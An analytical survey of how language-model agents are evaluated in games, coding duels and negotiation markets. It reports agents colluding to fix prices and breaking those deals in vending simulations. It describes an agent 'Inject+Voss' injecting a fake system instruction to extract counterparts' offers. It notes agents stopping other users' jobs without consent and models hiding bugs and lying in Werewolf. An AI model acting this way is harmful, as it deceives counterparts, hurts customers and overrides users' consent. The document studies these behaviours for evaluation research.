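Testing agents against opponents that never change removes most of the dependence on who else enters. In Game Arena's chess table, the weakest model has a rating of 0, so a weaker entrant would raise every other model's rating. To get a scale that doesn't depend on the entrants, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also matched the models against Stockfish, a chess engine that can play at several skill levels. Those levels have approximate ratings on an established list of chess engines, and a model that falls between two levels gets a rating between theirs. The estimate is less reliable for models weaker than the lowest level or stronger than the highest.

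*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) did the same for poker. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program far stronger than any of the models, and the researchers corrected the results for luck. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as many as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. A round-robin among the models of a single year cannot show progress like this. However, scores stay comparable only while the opponent stays the same, and the organisers plan to keep improving GTO Wizard AI, so they would need to keep the old version running as well.

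Grok 4 lost 60 big blinds per 100 hands in this test and Gemini 3 Pro lost 30, the reverse of their order in Game Arena. The margins of error are wide, and players in the GTO Wizard test also start with twice as many chips and see no earlier hands. But the reversal would be expected if Grok 4 earned its Game Arena rank by exploiting weak opponents' mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI makes few.

A fixed opponent also misses some weaknesses. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent that chooses at random, as a perfect player would, but an opponent that noticed the habit would win every round. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to the player it faces, so its results reveal moves that lose money against perfect play but not patterns that a rival could learn to exploit. The researchers suspect that language models have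 many such patterns.

StarSkirmish, the test in which language models write bots for *StarCraft*, turns results against reference opponents into a score from 0 to 100. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, describes the first version, from September 2026. Ten models each wrote five bots, which joined nine competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots. Every bot played every other six times. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games and averaged the ratings of each model's five bots to get R. The score is

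100 × [G(R) − G(weakest)] / [G(strongest) − G(weakest)],

where G is the average win probability that a rating implies against the twelve reference bots. The weakest demonstration bot thus scores 0 and Stardust, the best human-written one, scores 100.

Against three reference bots rated 0, 400 and 800, for example, a model rated 600 would have win probabilities of 97%, 76% and 24%, averaging 66%. The weakest bot would average 20% and the strongest 80%, so the model would score 76 on a scale where the weakest bot scores 0 and the strongest 100. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were effectively tied for first among the models.

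Each model-written bot played 72 games against the reference bots and 294 against the other 49 model-written bots. All of these games affected the ratings, so a new entrant could still move everyone's score on this scale a little. McPheeters could prevent this by counting only the games against the reference bots, but the margin of error would be wider.

Developers, or the agents themselves, can also prepare for fixed opponents. StarSkirmish lets each model play practice games within its one-hour limit against three demonstration bots and nine human-written ones. These appear to be the same twelve bots used for scoring, so a model can do well by finding tricks that work against them in particular. Testing the finished bots against a few opponents the models had never played would show how much of the score depends on such tricks.

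## What programming tournaments, chess and Werewolf have shown

In StarSkirmish, a model has to finish its bots before the scored games begin. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead lets models revise their programs after every round. Eight models from 2025 wrote programs for six games, including poker, Halite (a contest to gather resources), RobotRumble (a battle between teams of robots) and Core War, in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer.

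### Fifteen rounds of revision

Each round has two phases. First, both agents edit their own programs in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and up to 30 turns. The programs then play each other many times, and the software copies the logs of those games into both agents' project folders. An agent can't see its rival's code, and it keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it saved in its own files. The agent that wins more of the 15 rounds wins the tournament. Each of the 28 pairs of models played ten tournaments in each of the six games, for a total of 25,200 rounds.

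| Model | Overall Elo | Core War | Halite | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 1170 | 824 | 886 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 929 | 784 | 945 |

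The models' rankings varied from game to game. Sonnet 4.5 came first in three games, GPT-5 in two and o3 in one. GPT-5 mini came second in poker and last in Core War. A pass-or-fail coding test would not show these differences if all the programs ran correctly.

The chance of winning fell sharply after a loss. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a defeat, and o3 dropped from 65% to 26%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to rethink a failed strategy. Part of the drop, however, arises because a model loses most often to opponents that are better at the game. For example, a model that wins 95% of rounds in 60% of its match-ups and 35% in the other 40% would average 71%. After a loss, it is probably in one of the harder match-ups, so its chance of winning the next round is about 41%, even if it plays no worse after a defeat.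 Comparing rounds within each match-up would remove this effect.

The agents' work between rounds is better evidence of poor adaptation. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the records of this work, and its classifications matched the majority of three human judges in 88–94% of cases. In more than 65% of its rounds, each model except the two Claude models made changes that neither the logs nor any test supported. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%. In the game BattleSnake, Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported explanation for a defeat in 46% of rounds.

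Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* shows that language models can improve Core War programs over many rounds if the surrounding procedure leaves fewer steps to the model. The procedure evolves each new program to beat all the earlier ones, so it includes the tests against old programs that CodeClash's agents often skipped. The programs became more robust against human-written opponents they had never faced.

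Yang and colleagues also let three models read their opponents' code from the previous round in Core War. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%, although it opened the code in only 12.8% of rounds. Sonnet 4.5 opened it in 99.3% of rounds and did slightly worse than before. Access to the code didn't reliably raise win rates, but it couldn't have raised all three, because both sides had access and the three rates must add up to about 150%. Each model played only 20 tournaments under this rule, too few to give much weight to a change of a few points.

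The agents' working habits also differed greatly. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, many of them scripts it never used again, while o3 created fewer than five. Yang and colleagues found no link between these habits and winning. Fifteen rounds may be too few for an untidy project to hurt an agent's results.

### A ladder of human-written programs

To compare the models with people, Yang and colleagues collected 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and ranked them by playing them all against each other. A model starts with a copy of the weakest program and moves up the ranking one opponent at a time, playing seven rounds against each and keeping its code from one opponent to the next. Its score is the rank of the strongest opponent it beat in any of five runs.

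Rank 1 is the weakest program, so a higher number is better. GPT-5 mini reached rank 57 out of 58 in RobotRumble, beating every program except the strongest, and rank 260 out of 264 in Core War.

| Model | RobotRumble Elo against models | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | Core War Elo against models | Core War ladder (of 264) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
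| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

Yang and colleagues call the ladder results broadly consistent with the main leaderboard. But in each game, five of the six pairs among these four models rank in the opposite order on the ladder. The figures would match the head-to-head ratings much better if rank 1 were the strongest program, but the paper's appendix describes the order as weakest to strongest and treats a rise from 260 to 262 with a different scaffold as an improvement. The reversal may instead come from the format. A model has many more rounds to improve one program on the ladder, and counting only the best of five runs favours models with erratic results.

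The ladder results also support a milder conclusion than the paper's summary, in which top models lose every round against expert human programmers. Sonnet 4.5 did lose every round against one expert's program, but on the ladder all four models beat most of the human-written programs and then stalled. It is unclear how convincingly they beat them, because the main text requires a model to win a majority of the seven rounds, including the last, while the formula in the appendix requires only three wins, including the last.

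### Hiding and finding bugs

*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a different kind of programming contest. One agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. A second agent reviews the change without being told it contains a bug. The reviewer wins if its revised version passes the project's existing tests, the tests for the new feature and a secret set of tests for the bug. To rule out impossible tasks, the agent that wrote the bug must first find and repair it in a fresh session under the same conditions. Eleven combinations of model and scaffold played 1,500 turns on 15 projects.

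The top two agents succeeded in different ways. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold won 98.7% of its turns as reviewer and 11.3% as author. Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent ranked only seventh as a reviewer, with 88.7%, but came second overall because its bugs defeated the reviewer in 27.3% of turns, the highest share in the field. A test of bug repair alone would not have measured this strength.

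Opus 4.8 ranked eighth when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. It reviewed almost as well there (87.3%), but won only 7.3% of its turns as bug author. In CodeClash, by contrast, changing the scaffold moved no model more than two places on the ladder. The gap in *SWE-Duel* is also less certain than 150 turns per author would suggest, because all of an author's opponents faced the same 15 tasks. A few very well-hidden bugs could therefore account for much of the gap. When Minn and colleagues gave the tasks to a single reference reviewer, it failed on four of the 15 from mini-SWE-agent and one of the 15 from Claude Code.

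### Chess without a list of legal moves

In Game Arena, the models make the moves themselves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a chess tournament of 11 models, with 40 games per pair. On each turn, the model receives the current position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it chooses an illegal move, the software rejects it without giving a reason and allows up to three more attempts. If those also fail, the model loses the game.

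Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 1297. OpenAI's o3 followed at 1009. Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236, so its expected score against Gemini 3 Pro is about 0.2%.

The researchers used Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout the games. The models were roughly level in the opening, and differences appeared in the middlegame. All of them favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers repeated the tournament from 20 different starting positions. The rankings hardly changed, which suggests that the leaders didn't rank highly just because they knew one opening well.

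The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average because of illegal moves, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the two lowest-rated models, consistently needed more than five. In games with many retries, only 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. Leaving the king in check was a common error. A low rating in this test can therefore reflect trouble keeping track of the board as well as poor strategy, and a model might do better if it were given a list of legal moves.

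### Werewolf, role by role

Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves who know each other, and the rest are villagers, including a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to expel. The villagers win by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

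Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first had to adjust the rules. With Gemini 3 Pro in all eight seats, the villagers won 73.4% of games under the usual rules. The Seer could announce its role at once and have the Doctor protect it every night. Under the final rules, the Doctor cannot protect itself or protect the same player two nights in a row. A tied vote eliminates nobody, and the order of speaking and voting rotates. These changes reduced the villagers' win rate to 56.7%. The game is then fairly balanced for eight copies of Gemini 3 Pro, but one side might be much easier for another model.

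Eight models then played 31,472 games. Measuring skill separately for each role showed weaknesses that an overall win rate would have hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, who has to share secret knowledge without attracting suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their team in every role, while GPT-5 mini was weak throughout.

### The order changes between games

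The table ranks the eight models that played both games.

| Model | Chess rating | Place in chess | Place in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 4 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 8 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is

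ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two places. It equals 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones, and is near 0 for unrelated ones. Here Σd² is 32, so ρ is 1 − 192/504, or 0.62. The same calculation gives only 0.02 for chess and poker, where GPT-5.2 led and Gemini 3 Pro lost money.

Some of the individual reversals are well established. Grok 4 was better than Opus 4.5 at chess and worse at Werewolf, and their 95% intervals didn't overlap in either game. But eight models are too few to establish how closely skill in one game tracks skill in another. With a sample that small, ρ has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The eight also include two models from each of four developers, and models from one developer tend to share training methods, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated models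 would.

Similar overall ratings can hide such differences. In an earlier release of Game Arena's ten-game leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues rated Claude Opus 5 at 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 243. Opus 5 beat Sol in every board game of pure strategy except chess, and Sol won in poker and bargaining. Each model also generated roughly two to three times as much reasoning as the other in the games where it did better. The results may therefore partly reflect how much each model reasoned in each game, rather than how well it would play with the same amount of reasoning in every game.

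### Do arenas and fixed benchmarks agree?

Opus 4.5's chess rating would have been a poor guide to its other abilities. Around the time of the chess tournament, it led LiveBench, a fixed benchmark of reasoning, coding and mathematics, with an overall score of 76.2 and a coding score of 79.7, according to the website Aigazine. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.2 overall and Gemini 3 Flash 73.7. The three models were within three points of each other on LiveBench but more than 1,000 rating points apart in chess.

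*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) measured the agreement across more models. Its 18 entrants, which included some models at several reasoning settings, played 918 puzzle duels. In each round, one model writes a short program and must supply an input that makes it return "true". If that input doesn't work, the opponent scores. If it does, the opponent tries to find a working input. The round is a draw if the opponent succeeds, and the first model scores if the opponent fails. The table shows how the duel ratings correlated with five fixed benchmarks.

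| Fixed benchmark | Spearman's ρ with duel rating |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 0.84 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.77 |
| TextQuests (text adventure games) | 0.77 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.72 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.69 |

All five correlations are statistically significant. But the entrants range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, a gap in ability that would show up on almost any test. Among the five highest-rated entrants, the correlation with SWE-Bench Pro falls from 0.72 to −0.20, and with ARC-AGI from 0.84 to 0.30. Five models are too few to estimate either correlation well, but the high correlations across all entrants may not apply when choosing between leading models.

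Arena and benchmark results can agree well overall and still differ widely for individual models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and Gemini 3 Flash 38.6%, yet their Game Arena chess ratings were 122 and 1297. Changing the reasoning setting of a single model version can also affect its arena rating much more than its benchmark score. GPT-5.5 had a duel rating of 1445 at its highest reasoning setting and 739 at a low one, while its score on GPQA Diamond fell only from 93.5% to 91.0%. A comparison between an arena and a benchmark should therefore match the reasoning settings as well as the model versions.

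The duels also reward a model for judging the limits of its own ability, which most fixed benchmarks don't test. The model that wrote the puzzle got its own answer wrong in 28% of rounds and defeated its opponent with a valid puzzle in only about 16%, so the ratings depend heavily on this skill.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) found weaker agreement in a smaller comparison. It ranked five models by their scores in dialogue games and compared that order with four other rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The result was 0.60 for Arena's human votes, 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, 0.20 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 for BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Five models form only ten pairs, so 0.60 means that eight pairs were in the same order and two were not. Two random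 orders would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so the paper is right to present these figures only as descriptions of the five models.

### What a win in Werewolf means

A werewolf usually has to lie to win, so a model's results in that role depend on its willingness to lie as well as its skill. As a rough model,

win rate = w × s + (1 − w) × h,

where w is the share of games in which the model lies when a lie would help, s is its win rate in those games and h is its win rate in the others. Suppose h is 20% for two models. One always lies and wins 45% of its games. The other lies in half its games and wins 70% of those, so its overall win rate is also 45%. The second model is the better liar and the less willing one, but the two look identical on a leaderboard.

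The prompt also affects how willing a model is to play to win. Game Arena tells each Werewolf player to put its team's victory above its own survival. The chess prompt asks for the "strongest move", because a model might otherwise reasonably choose to play a friendly game. Such instructions make a competition fairer, since all the models pursue the same goal. But the results then show what a model does when told to win, which may differ from what it would do if left to choose.

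Ratings by role help only a little in explaining a model's performance. A model that does well as a villager and badly as a werewolf may be reluctant to lie, but it may also be bad at coordinating with its partner. Simple measures of behaviour can also mislead. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that about 65% of each model's identifications were correct, partly because players tend to follow the group's choice. A player may also vote against its private belief to keep its role hidden.

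The researchers nevertheless recommend Werewolf as a setting for safety research. The same model has to deceive in some games and detect deception in others, and no real person gets hurt. The software stores every player's role, so it can identify many lies with certainty. Each model also writes reasoning that the other players can't see, which researchers can compare with its public messages. To begin to separate a model's willingness to lie from its skill at lying, they could run the same games with several prompts, including some that don't ask it to win, and count how often it lies.

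A high win rate as a werewolf is good evidence that a model can deceive other models under these rules, but much weaker evidence that it would deceive a user, because the rules of Werewolf permit lying and all the players expect it. A low win rate doesn't prove honesty, since a model that lies badly also loses. *SWE-Duel* has the same limitation. Its agents hide bugs because the instructions require it, so a high score as author shows that a model can sabotage code when asked, but not whether it would do so on its own. To study whether it would, researchers would need tasks in which deception or sabotage would help the model but nobody has asked for it or allowed it.

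## Negotiation and markets between agents

Both sides can gain from a sale, and neither gains if they fail to agree, whereas in Werewolf one side's win is the other's loss. A win rate is therefore a poor summary of a negotiation, because it records which side did better but not whether either side gained.

### Measuring one sale

Suppose an item costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so their combined gain, called the surplus, is 40 at any price. A side's share of surplus is the part it receives. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Efficiency is the surplus the parties achieve, counting failed talks as zero, divided by the maximum possible surplus.

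Suppose the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. Half of all buyers accept a price of 90, and 95% accept 80.

| Average result | Asking 90 | Asking 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per closed deal | 90 | 80 |
| Seller's share of surplus in closed deals | 75% | 50% |
| Agreement rate | 50% | 95% |
| Seller's gain per negotiation | 15 | 19 |
| Buyer's gain per negotiation | 5 | 19 |
| Total surplus per negotiation | 20 | 38 |
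| Efficiency | 50% | 95% |

Asking 80 is better for both sides and nearly doubles the total surplus. But asking 90 looks better when measured by the price per closed deal, because that measure leaves out the half of the negotiations that earned the seller nothing. A win rate has the same fault if a win means getting more than the other side and the organisers ignore ties and failed talks. A seller who asks 90 then wins every negotiation that counts, while one who asks 80 never wins.

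The seller's average gain is the product of three quantities:

agreement rate × surplus per deal × seller's share,

which is 0.5 × 40 × 0.75 = 15 for the higher price and 0.95 × 40 × 0.5 = 19 for the lower one.

When price is the only issue, efficiency equals the agreement rate. With several issues, two sides can agree and still waste much of the surplus. Suppose a landlord can gain up to 30 points on the rent and 10 on the moving date, while the tenant can gain up to 10 on the rent and 30 on the date. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 20 points, but each would get 30 if the landlord got the rent it wants and the tenant got its date. The halfway deal is therefore 67% efficient.

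### Winning more without earning more

An early test of language models shows that a model's win rate can differ from how much it gains. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, where pairs of models from 2023 traded resources, haggled over a price or split $100. The win rate excluded ties, including games that ended without a deal.

In one experiment, GPT-4 negotiated with copies of itself, and the researchers told the second player how to behave. Each pairing played 80 games. Pretending to be desperate raised the second player's win rate and increased its payoff by as much as 20%. In games where the players split $100, the second player almost never got more than half without such instructions. When the researchers told it to be cunning and to insult its opponent, it won 82% of the decisive games, but its average payoff stayed at about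 $49 because many of the talks collapsed and left both players with nothing.

### A tournament of written instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in a much larger test, a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents met in a round-robin and bargained over the price of a table or a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The preliminary and final rounds together produced 180,098 negotiations. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions.

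The organisers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, what impression it left on its counterpart, and how few messages it needed. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points and received 500 if the talks failed. The 500 points represent what it could get elsewhere, so a deal worth less than that is worse than no deal.

The researchers had another language model rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. In the contract negotiations, warm agents closed more deals and earned more points on average than cold ones, but they earned fewer points in the deals they closed. Their average was higher because fewer of their talks failed, as with the seller who asks 80. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but failed to reach agreement more often. When the only issue was price, they still did better on average,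 even counting failed talks.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics. So many counterparts walked away that it struggled to claim value. The release slightly overstates its case in presenting warmth as the key to success. Warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. The ranking also gave agents credit for pleasing their counterparts.

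Another agent, "Inject+Voss", did very well at claiming value by tricking its counterparts. It sent them what looked like a system instruction to list their planned offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, then held out for that final offer. Its counterparts rated the experience of negotiating with it in the bottom 12%. Each negotiation was a one-off, so the bad impression could not hurt it in later deals.

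### Stronger models get better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran the reverse experiment, in which the model varied. It set up a week-long market among 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without human help. The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One all-Opus market was real, and the employees exchanged the goods after their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

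For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so the stronger model was worth roughly 12–13% of the price to either side. These differences transfer surplus between buyer and seller without creating any.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Some of those deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users, who were competing for the same goods, so they don't necessarily represent extra surplus. Only a comparison with an all-Haiku market could show whether better agents increase the total number of deals.

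Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. But the evidence on overall satisfaction is limited. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The split is also compatible with three-quarters of users preferring Opus.

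Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices, whereas the style of the instructions mattered in the MIT competition. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the competition had hundreds of times as many negotiations, enough to detect much smaller effects, and its entrants wrote detailed strategies rather than stating a few wishes in a ten-minute interview.

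### The first offer usually wins

With many sellers, an agent also has to find the right one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and place orders. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The gain to customer i from transaction j is

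U(i,j) = V(i) × F(i,j) − P(j),

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives the customer a gain of $22, while an unsuitable one that charges $15 gives a loss of $15.

The main score, consumer welfare, is the sum of these gains. It leaves out what businesses gain or lose, so a $5 discount raises the score by $5 even though the total surplus doesn't change.

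When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare. Welfare was lower with an ordinary text search, and fell further as the list of businesses grew. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

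The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Across models, the first of three proposals won 60–100% of the time and the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%), when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A business could therefore gain more sales by replying faster than by improving its food.

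How much this habit harms customers is less clear. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical, and the researchers also report no difference in quality between the early and late proposals. An agent that takes the first of three equally good offers loses nothing. To measure the harm, testers could make the last offer the best one and record how much surplus the agents give up.

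### Agents that fix prices

Sellers can also raise their profits by agreeing not to compete. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, several agents each run a simulated vending machine at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there, which raised the price of bottled water to $3.

In a later run, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed over a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), reported that the models were buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 nevertheless finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

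Each seller has a short-term incentive to cheat on an agreed price. Suppose 300 customers buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. If three sellers all charge $2.15, each makes a profit of 100 × $0.65 = $65. If one charges $2.14, it makes 300 × $0.64 = $192 and its rivals make nothing until they cut their prices too. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Axelrod used in his tournaments, except that here cooperation between the players hurts the customers, who are outside the game.

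The agents' bank balances don't show that harm. Suppose 100 people buy a bottle at $2, but only 60 buy at $3, and the other 40 value a bottle at $2.50 on average. If each bottle costs the sellers $1.50, the higher price raises their profit from $50 to $90. The 60 remaining customers pay $60 more in total, and the 40 who drop out lose the $20 they would have gained in total by buying at $2. Customers are $80 worse off and sellers are $40 better off, a net loss of $40. An arena that ranks agents by profit rewards this price increase. Reporting customers' gains alongside the balances would help distinguish good management from price-fixing.

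Agents have proposed fixing prices in simulated auctions as well as in vending machine tests. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes sellers who proposed minimum prices to one another. In one game, DeepSeek R1 suggested a floor of 66 when the cost was 65. The quotations come from games that received the maximum score for illegality, so they show that models propose such schemes but not how often. A proposal also doesn't mean that the sellers will keep to the agreed price, as the case of Sol and its rivals shows.

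### When everyone has their own agent

Even agents that don't set out to exploit anyone can produce a bad result together, and making an agent better for its user could make the group worse off. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, share a computing budget that covers only one job. Ana's job is worth 10 and Ben's is worth 30. If Ana's agent claims the budget first, it serves Ana perfectly, but the group gets 10 instead of 30.

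*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this kind of conflict in 77 scenarios. It compared a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share a limited overnight budget for AI use. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64% and a team whose members could message one another scored 30%. With Sonnet 5, the scores were 32% and 12%.

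Besides selfishness, another cause was that many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, the teams beat the coordinator in the scenarios with four and eight users.

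In another set of scenarios, an urgent patient needs an appointment at a fully booked clinic. Someone must move a routine appointment to make room and then rebook the displaced patient. The table shows how often both patients got appointments when information about the urgent patient arrived over several calls.

| Model | One agent for all patients | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
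| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

Sol ranked first when it worked alone but third when each patient had a separate agent, so the most capable individual agent doesn't necessarily make the best team. Qwen's rank is less certain because its coordinator ran at a low reasoning setting.

Better instructions made a large difference here too. Across all the clinic scenarios, the Opus 5 teams' score rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84.3% without these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better.

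A high group score can also hide harm to one person. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores than other runs of the same scenario. Another language model judged whether the users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

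A more mundane problem arose in the personal-assistant scenarios, where agents place a shared order or booking and one user has a special request, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in about half the cases it had not yet read it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded. When rerun without the rule, 46% succeeded, so the rule itself added about 27 percentage points.

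### Tests with a scripted counterpart

A fixed benchmark can test negotiation by replacing the other side with a script. For example, a scripted buyer might accept any price up to 80 and refuse anything higher. Using a script makes results as repeatable and comparable as those on any other fixed benchmark.

Bianchi and colleagues used scripted offers to examine GPT-4's reasoning in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In the usual version, GPT-4 accepted almost any offer above zero, which is the best reply for a player who cares only about money. When the researchers added an extra turn at the start, GPT-4 rejected many low offers, even though the final choice was still between the offer and nothing. Because the offers were the same in both versions, the difference must come from how GPT-4 understood the situation.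 GPT-4 sometimes named the game in its reasoning, so it may have remembered the right answer to the familiar version.

A scripted opponent, like the fixed poker opponent GTO Wizard AI, doesn't adapt to an agent's habits, such as always lowering its price after three refusals. It also can't join or break a cartel.

Bianchi and colleagues tested feigned desperation against a standard GPT-4. Using a fixed model as the counterpart is a compromise between a fixed benchmark and a competitive arena, because the counterpart responds to what the agent says but does not learn from one negotiation to the next.

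Andon Labs has both a solo test and an arena. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which one agent runs the vending business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers, including dishonest ones. Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in that version. Opus 5's $11,182 in the arena can't be compared with that figure to measure improvement between the models, because rivals' prices affected Opus 5's sales.

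### Do simulated buyers behave like people?

A test between AI agents closely resembles a real negotiation in which both sides are agents, provided it includes the models that the agent being tested will actually meet. If that agent will negotiate with people instead, errors in how the simulated buyer imitates a person can change which strategy looks best.

One likely error is that simulated buyers agree too easily. In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems negotiate prices and quantities as suppliers and retailers. The systems bargained much as people do but were more willing to close a deal. In the worked sale, suppose simulated buyers accept 90 in 70% of cases and always accept 80. The seller then earns an average of 21 by asking 90 and 20 by asking 80, so asking 90 looks better in the test even though it earns less from real buyers.

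Simulated feelings are also only a rough guide to people's feelings. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared AI agents' ratings of a negotiation with human ratings, the correlation was 0.58, so one explained about a third of the variation in the other. Simulations assign the value a buyer places on an item, but this can be hard to establish for a real person. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. This counted as a completed deal regardless of what a second snowboard was worth to him.

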